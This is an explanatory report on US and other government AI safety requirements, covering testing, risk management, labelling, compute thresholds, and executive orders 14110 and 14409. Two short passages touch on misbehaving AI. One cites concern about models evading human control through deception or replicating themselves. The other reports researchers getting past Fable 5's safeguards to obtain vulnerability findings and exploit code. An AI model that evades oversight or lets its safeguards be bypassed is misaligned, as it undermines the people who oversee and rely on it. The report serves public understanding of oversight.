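# Government requirements for AI safety testing, risk management and content labelling

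## What these requirements are and where governments get the power to impose them

AI safety requirements are demands that governments make of the companies that build artificial intelligence and the organisations that use it. Four recur across the United States, the European Union and China: test a system before releasing it, manage its risks through a documented process, label the content it generates, and monitor it once people are using it. Some of these requirements are laws that carry penalties, but others, including several of the best known, are voluntary, so the legal basis of each one matters.

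### The four duties in one hospital

Imagine a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines and drafts messages for nurses to send. A software company trains the model and builds the product. A hospital buys it and puts it on its patient website. (The example is imaginary, and no single law demands everything in it.)

Testing starts before the company hands over the model. Engineers measure how often it gives a wrong dose and whether it identifies emergencies that need an ambulance. They also red-team it, which means that people or programs deliberately try to make it fail, for instance by getting it to reveal another patient's records. A government worried about the model itself would want different tests, such as whether it can break into computer systems. The hospital then does its own testing, because its patients may be older or sicker than the ones the company had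 in mind. Clinicians would try the chatbot on typical local questions and read the answers before any patient uses it.

Risk management is the wider process that testing is part of. The company lists what could go wrong, judges how likely and how bad each problem would be, changes the product (say, by blocking answers about children's doses) and checks whether the change worked. It repeats these steps for the next version. The hospital decides which questions must go to a nurse and names someone with the authority to switch the chatbot off.

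Labelling means telling patients they are talking to a machine, and marking synthetic content so that people or software can recognise it later. If the chatbot produces a video on how to use an inhaler, the company would build in a watermark or attach metadata about the file's origin, and the hospital would have to keep either one intact. It is harder to decide how labelling applies to a message that the chatbot drafts and a nurse rewrites.

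The hospital and the company both need to monitor the system after release, because each can see something the other can't. The hospital knows when a patient has followed bad advice and come to harm, while the company can see the same mistake turning up in forty hospitals. So the hospital keeps logs and reports failures, and the company collects the reports, fixes the fault and, under some laws, tells the government about serious incidents.

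Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, a voluntary framework published on 26 January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. In a 2020 statute, Congress directed NIST to write it. The framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and lines of responsibility and applies at every stage, while "map", "measure" and "manage" apply to a particular system at a particular stage. In the hospital, naming the person with the off switch is governing, listing the ways a patient could come to harm is mapping, counting wrong doses is measuring, and blocking the dangerous answers is managing. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 is being revised, partly because the White House told the agency in its AI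 Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST has also published a companion profile for generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure (April 2026).

### Six kinds of instrument

A government can put any of the four duties into several legal forms, and the form settles whether a company may say no.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
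|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Anyone it covers, companies included | The EU AI Act |
| Regulation | An agency, using power from a statute | Anyone within reach of that power | US rules for makers of medical devices |
| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies; others only through a further legal power | Executive Order 14110 of 2023 |
| Agency guidance | An agency | Usually no company directly; it explains how the agency reads the law | US advice on which clinical software counts as a device |
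| Technical standard | A standards body | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts it | The international standard on AI terminology |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's urging | Nobody, as a matter of public law | The September 2026 accord between AI companies and the White House |

The names of these instruments can be misleading. The EU AI Act is formally a "regulation", but in European usage that means legislation that applies directly in every member state, so it belongs in the first row. The accord in the last row is a document that technology executives signed at a White House event. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. A contract can also make a voluntary instrument binding. If the hospital's purchase contract requires the chatbot's maker to follow NIST's framework, the maker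 must do so, but only because it signed the contract.

### How far an executive order reaches

In *Executive Orders*, an introduction for the US Congress, Richards (2021) explains that a president's order has legal force only if its authority comes from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Richards draws this rule from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The steel companies sued and won. Justice Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more than the majority's, that the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

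Requirements are easiest to impose on agencies, because the president runs the executive branch and can tell it what to do. Private companies are outside that branch, so an order needs some other way to influence them, and there are three main ways.

A statute is the most direct source of power to impose these requirements. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise contracts needed for national defence. President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic. Executive Order 14110 relied on the same act to require AI developers to report test results.

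The government can also set requirements as a customer, because a 1949 procurement statute lets the president set policies for federal purchasing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, courts generally uphold conditions on contractors that have some connection to economy and efficiency in procurement, and an "attenuated link" may be enough. But some courts threw out President Biden's vaccination and minimum-wage rules for contractors as going beyond the statute, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Federal News Network, citing the research service's analysis, noted that companies can avoid such conditions by not selling to the government. In AI, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites a July 2025 order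 that stops the federal government from using models with "ideological biases", though companies can still sell such models to other customers.

An agency can similarly attach conditions to a grant if the law behind the grant allows it. It can also steer grant money towards work it favours. For example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs the budget office to look for grant money for developers of AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities.

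That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also treats agencies and companies differently. It says agencies "shall" build a testing process within 60 days, but gives developers a "voluntary framework" for letting the government see their models early. Section 3(c) adds that the section does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

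On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, noted that legal definitions did not change for the time being. By November, NIST (2026) was inviting comments on a draft about attacks on "SI systems", but in December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still wrote "AI".

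Orders are also easy to undo, because a president can revoke them without a vote in Congress. Richards traces an order the first President Bush issued in 1992, which required federal contractors to post a workplace notice about union membership. Clinton revoked it in 1993, the second President Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda.

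Revoking an executive order doesn't automatically undo what agencies did under it. A follow-up order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, told officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to "suspend, revise, or rescind" whatever conflicted with the new policy, or to propose doing so where the law did not allow an immediate change. It gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda. Congress can keep a president from simply revoking an order's terms by writing them into a statute, as it did with some sanctions on Russia. A president then has to follow the statute's procedure to end those sanctions.

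### Developers and deployers, models and uses

The imaginary company is a developer, which makes the system, and the hospital is a deployer, which uses it. Each law defines these roles differently, and real supply chains are longer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it for others, the end user who types the questions, and whoever retrains the model or builds tools around it. Often one firm trains a general model, a second turns it into a medical chatbot, and the hospital offers it to patients. The second firm is then both a deployer of the model and the developer of the chatbot. If the hospital retrains the model on its own records, it also takes over some of the developer's work.

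A rule can apply to a model or to a particular use of it. A rule on a model covers what the model can do, whoever uses it, and naturally falls on the firm that trained it. A rule on a use covers what a system does in a particular setting, so a chatbot would face medical scrutiny when it advises on doses but not when it writes birthday poems. The EU AI Act has both kinds of rule. The boundary between them is unclear because there is no agreed point at which a "model" becomes a "system". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count the weights (the model's learned numbers) and source code as the model and everything built around them as the system, and they ask regulators to settle the matter.

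### Compute thresholds

Rules attached to models need some way to pick out which models they cover, ideally before anyone has been harmed. The usual answer is a compute threshold: a number of arithmetic operations used in training, above which a legal duty or presumption applies. A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and a language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

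training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is a count of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The example would therefore need about 200,000 of these chips for a week, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

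The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26. A model trained with nearly 4 × 10^25 operations would therefore have had extra duties in Europe but no duty to report in the United States. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the thresholds represents only roughly 20 months of growth.

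Heim and Koessler's case for training compute thresholds is largely practical. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute also tracks the cost of training, a threshold spares small firms. But Heim and Koessler want the threshold used only as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. They think a developer's obligations should then depend on the results of that scrutiny.

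The main objection is that capability can rise with little or no additional training compute. Some of the evidence comes from Heim and Koessler's own paper, which reports that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain would bring a model trained with 7.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold, level with the 405-billion-parameter model. Yet the paper advises regulators not to count fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run, because it usually adds only about 1% to the total. The EU AI Act does count fine-tuning, but adding 1% will rarely push a model over a threshold.

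Other gains come after training. A model can get better answers by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this extra computation solves problems that larger base models cannot. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a big one, a technique called distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that distillation separates what a model can do from the size of its own training run. Ansari adds that the software around a model, such as tools and memory, can turn a modest model into a capable agent. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that computes more at the time of use. The thresholds in the EU act and the revoked US order do not count computation at the time of use.

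This is a serious problem for a threshold used alone, but a smaller one for a threshold used as a filter. It has grown since 2024, when Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to loosen only gradually. Ansari would also keep thresholds as a "pre-screen", so the two papers disagree less about the number itself than about how much regulators need to add to it.

One alternative is to measure capability directly, as Executive Order 14409 does by using a classified test of a model's hacking skills instead of a compute figure. This comes closer to measuring what governments worry about, but it gives less warning, because the test can't be run until there is a model to test, while a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

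## Executive Order 14110 and compulsory reporting of test results, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and its subjects include visas for AI researchers, discrimination in housing, the screening of synthetic DNA and the government's own use of AI. Nearly all of it sets tasks and deadlines for federal agencies, but Section 4.2 required private companies developing the largest models to tell the Commerce Department what they were training and how their safety tests had turned out.

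### What companies had to report

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. To meet the definition, a model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from using those abilities.

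A developer can't apply that definition before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. President Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical thresholds and supplied interim ones. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed some changes in a draft rule (Federal Register, 2024).

| What triggers a report | Interim threshold, October 2023 | Commerce's proposal, September 2024 |
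|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same figure, handled in a separate survey |
| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | Capacity above 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second, at one site or several |

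Running at full speed, a cluster of the threshold size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations and 17 minutes to reach the biological threshold. Models of DNA and proteins tend to be much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold would have missed them. Elsewhere, the order singles out biological weapons as a concern.

Developers had to report "on an ongoing basis" about three things:

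- **Training.** They had to describe current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights.** They had to say who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security surrounded them. (Anyone who steals the weights has the model.)
- **Red-team results.** They had to hand over test results and describe what they had done to improve them.

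NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each one.

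Companies did not need a licence to release a model under section 4.2, which set no pass mark and gave no official the power to stop a release. A company that had sent in its report could release its model the same day, however badly the tests had gone. The section did not clearly force companies to run tests either, since the interim duty covered only the tests they had already chosen to run. The White House sometimes implied a stricter requirement. In January 2024 its special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, told a reporter that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies "need to meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024). LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from a legal research institute, concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need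 new legislation.

Section 4.2 also covered foreign developers who rent American computers, under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president only told the Commerce Department to propose regulations. These would have required US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for cyberattacks, and required foreign resellers of their services to check customers' identities.

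### The argument over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Its best-known powers, in Title I, let the president require companies to fill government orders first. The reporting duty rested on a less well-known provision, section 705 in Title VII, which lets the president demand information "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act. This expressly includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

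The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which normally runs such studies, explained the connection in its draft rule. Arms makers already use AI to manoeuvre aircraft and process radar signals, and would want to build more capable models into their products. The government therefore had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It also had to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

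Republicans in Congress criticised the order. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent and concerning. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports her point that he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". She objected that developers had to tell the government if they were even considering building novel AI systems, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The order did cover companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a model, but only very large models, so most developers had nothing to report.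 Akin Gump's *House Committees Hold Hearings on AI Implementation and IP Protections* (2024) reports that Gerry Connolly, the committee's senior Democrat at the hearing, rejected the charge of overreach. One witness, Adam Thierer, agreed with a Republican member that Congress would be better suited to regulate AI, in an exchange printed in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

Mehra (2025) made the fullest legal case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Mehra concedes that Section 705 is broad, but argues that it covers only information needed to administer the rest of the act, which is about the supply of critical goods. Presidents have used the act for oil pipelines, rare minerals and ventilators. AI is not in short supply, so Mehra suspects that the reports were really meant to inform future regulation.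 Mehra adds that a court might apply the "major questions doctrine", under which judges hesitate to read a broadly worded statute as granting power over matters of great economic or political significance.

Mehra quotes aims such as labelling AI content and preventing discrimination to show that the reporting duty had little to do with defence, but those phrases come from the order's opening statements of policy. Section 4.2 names the national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the interim red-teaming list is mostly about weapons and hacking. The burden on companies was probably modest too. By the bureau's own estimate, the proposed rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or roughly two and a half full-time jobs, and Mehra offers no alternative figure. Mehra also accepts that a president could use the act to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities,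 provided the order tied the demand to specific foreign threats, so the disagreement is partly about how Biden justified the reports.

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, defended the order's legal basis. Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense" several times to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes well outside arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. The bureau had also studied the AI industry under its survey powers in 1994. Bullock admits that such studies were traditionally one-off, while Biden wanted reports with no end date, but finds nothing in the act that forbids continuous reporting. Bullock thinks critics would struggle to show that the order was unlawful, though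 they could fairly call it bad policy.

Bullock's argument seems stronger on the text of section 705, because a study of what an industry can do doesn't require a shortage first. But the open-ended reporting was new, and the order was revoked before any court had ruled on it.

The dispute returned in February 2026, when the Trump administration's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and called that "an enormous escalation" from the reporting duty that Republicans had attacked as overreach. Rozenshtein also noted that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't cover AI.

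### The survey and the rule that Commerce never finished

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. The draft rule of 11 September 2024 would have replaced this single survey with a permanent routine:

1. Four times a year, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run or a cluster above the threshold.
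2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up question.
4. A company that no longer had anything to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

The rule would have covered US citizens and residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the country. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and said the 10^26 figure exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". At that point, the government would therefore have learned mostly about planned models.

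Bullock pointed out that the bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so officials could have changed them as the technology changed. Companies that refused to answer would have risked civil and criminal penalties. The large developers did not oppose compulsory reporting. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to answer. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected on principle, arguing that the act is an emergency statute.

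In October 2024, Bullock expected an amended version of the proposed rule to take effect soon unless the next administration scrapped it. The Commerce Department never issued a final rule. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the original proposal.

Outsiders know little about who complied with the survey. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 29 January announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the developers of "the most powerful AI systems". In a statement marking the order's first year, the Department of Commerce said that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. The department did not publish the reports, and the act bars officials from disclosing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. This secrecy made it easier for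 companies to be frank, but it also means that nobody outside the government can tell how thorough the reports were or whether officials acted on them.

### Synthetic content

Section 4.5 dealt with the labelling of AI-generated text, images, sound and video. It assigned work to government bodies and placed no duty on private companies. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on methods for tracking where content came from, for watermarking and detecting synthetic content, and for preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance. After another 180 days, the White House budget office was to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they published. The council that writes federal purchasing rules was to consider whether to change those rules.

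NIST did the technical work, publishing a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in April 2024 and the final version that November. The later steps were too slow to be finished before the change of president. Even if every agency had met its deadline, the instructions on labelling government content would not have been due until June 2025, five months after the order was revoked.

The White House also sought voluntary action from technology companies. Its *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 26 July lists a "call to action" that invited them to help curb image-based sexual abuse, including abuse with AI-generated images.

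### Health care

Section 8(b) of the order, on health, gave tasks to the Department of Health and Human Services, but it did not require a hospital with a faulty chatbot, for example, to do anything new. Three of the tasks directly concerned testing and monitoring.

The department had 90 days to set up an AI task force, which then had a year to write a strategic plan. The plan was to cover human oversight of AI output, documentation to help hospitals judge whether a tool suits local conditions, and monitoring of how tools perform over time and across patient groups. The department created the task force on time and published the plan on 10 January 2025, ten days before the order was revoked.

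Within 180 days the department also had to direct its agencies to develop a strategy for judging the quality of AI tools in health care. The strategy was to include an "AI assurance policy" for evaluating tools before they reached the market and checking them afterwards against real-world data. In April 2024 the White House announced that the department had developed a strategy. The order's deadline applied only to the instruction to begin this work, so the department could meet it long before the assurance policy was finished.

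The department's most novel task was to set up a programme, with Patient Safety Organizations, to record clinical errors caused by AI. Hospitals can voluntarily report mistakes to these organizations. The programme was to create a common way of identifying such errors, write specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed patients, and use the data to recommend ways of avoiding them. At the order's first anniversary the White House said that the department had established the programme. But the order required only specifications for the repository, and the recommendations were to be "informal guidelines". Clinics did not have to report errors, so the programme would probably miss many of them. A separate rule on prediction tools in health-record software, issued in the same period under its own statute, was binding on the software's makers.

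### What agencies completed

After 90 days, the White House said that agencies had met every deadline so far, some of them early, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). The July fact sheet added that the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security had reported the results of trials of AI for finding vulnerabilities in government software.

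Independent checks covered less of the order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 of the order's requirements on management and hiring in 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried them out. This is good evidence that officials took the deadlines seriously, but those requirements had little to do with testing models. Agencies could also complete many of the order's tasks just by writing a plan or opening a consultation.

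The order required Homeland Security to work NIST's voluntary risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power grids. Other agencies were then to take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines compulsory. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework, to make it harder for an attacker to order the genes of a dangerous pathogen.

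### The revocation and what outlived it

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the instruction to collect reports from developers and the agencies' duty to complete their unfinished tasks. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department had sent its survey under powers that a 2012 order had delegated to it, so a later administration could probably survey AI companies again without asking Congress.

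The revocation order, which the White House reprinted in a message to Congress, and the follow-up order in the Federal Register both required Trump's officials to review the work already done under Executive Order 14110. Where an agency could not change a conflicting rule at once, the follow-up order required it to grant every exemption that the rule and the law allowed until it could. Documents that NIST had already published remained, including its generative AI profile of July 2024, which Executive Order 14110 had commissioned and which is still available for voluntary use. The budget office rewrote the memoranda on agencies' own use of AI rather than dropping them.

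The most important survivor of the order's revocation was the US AI Safety Institute, which the order had never mentioned. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop methods for testing them. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary and did not depend on section 4.2, so the revocation did not end them.

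In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing. Much of the testing work continued, but the government could no longer require companies to share their results. CAISI tests American companies' models by agreement, and Executive Order 14409 of 2026 kept early government access voluntary.

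## Executive Order 14409 and government review before release in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, just over sixteen months after he revoked Executive Order 14110. The new order invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. It addresses only the risk that people will use these models to break into computer systems. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models that were already on the market, and Anthropic took both offline. Since then, much of the debate about the order has been over whether a company can really refuse to take part.

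### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside assessment by Epoch AI, separates two skills that an attacker needs. One is finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software, and the other is writing an exploit, which turns that weakness into an attack.

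Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal based on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

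The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that its advantage in this area was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

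*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes the model as "a step up", with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The US government first responded by expanding voluntary testing. On 5 May CAISI, the government's testing centre, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). CAISI already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic was also working with officials on the approach that became the June order.

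### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days to build a review process: the Treasury; the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, got only a consulting role.

Section 3(a) directs these departments to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. Officials share their assessments with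 developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model that it is still developing counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If the model does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply during this time.
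3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end with the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly set the government's window at 90 days.

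Like Biden's order, this one sets no threshold that a model must meet in testing. It does not specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming. It also covers fewer risks, because its definition includes models only for their hacking ability, whereas Biden's also included help with biological weapons and the evasion of human control.

Section 3(c), the clause against compulsory licensing, applies only to section 3 itself. Section 5 preserves any powers that other laws give to agencies, and provides that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. Section 3(c) would therefore give little help to a company that faced a licensing demand under another law.

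### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

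Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

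The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. The two sides disagree about how serious this was.

The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's behaviour. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the episode had damaged trust. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially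 halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic published its test results on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and has an interest in the outcome, but the results are specific enough for others to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had already signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Outsiders cannot properly weigh the two accounts because they have not seen the assessment on which the Commerce Department based its action.

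#### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that certain exports need a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

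Mayer Brown found both hard to apply to Fable 5. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive a copy, and the department said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners everywhere. However, Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

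The point about remote use seems the most damaging, because it comes from the department's own opinions, which were still on its website at the end of June. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. On 18 June, lawmakers asked the department to confirm which regulation it had used and to explain how it was distinguishing between advanced models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

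#### The terms of the reversal

The department eased the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

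In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick kept the option of bringing back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

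Anthropic's commitments went further. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside them, and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government research. It presented these as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. But Lutnick's letter had attached a penalty to part of that cooperation, which Anthropic had previously been free to end at any time.

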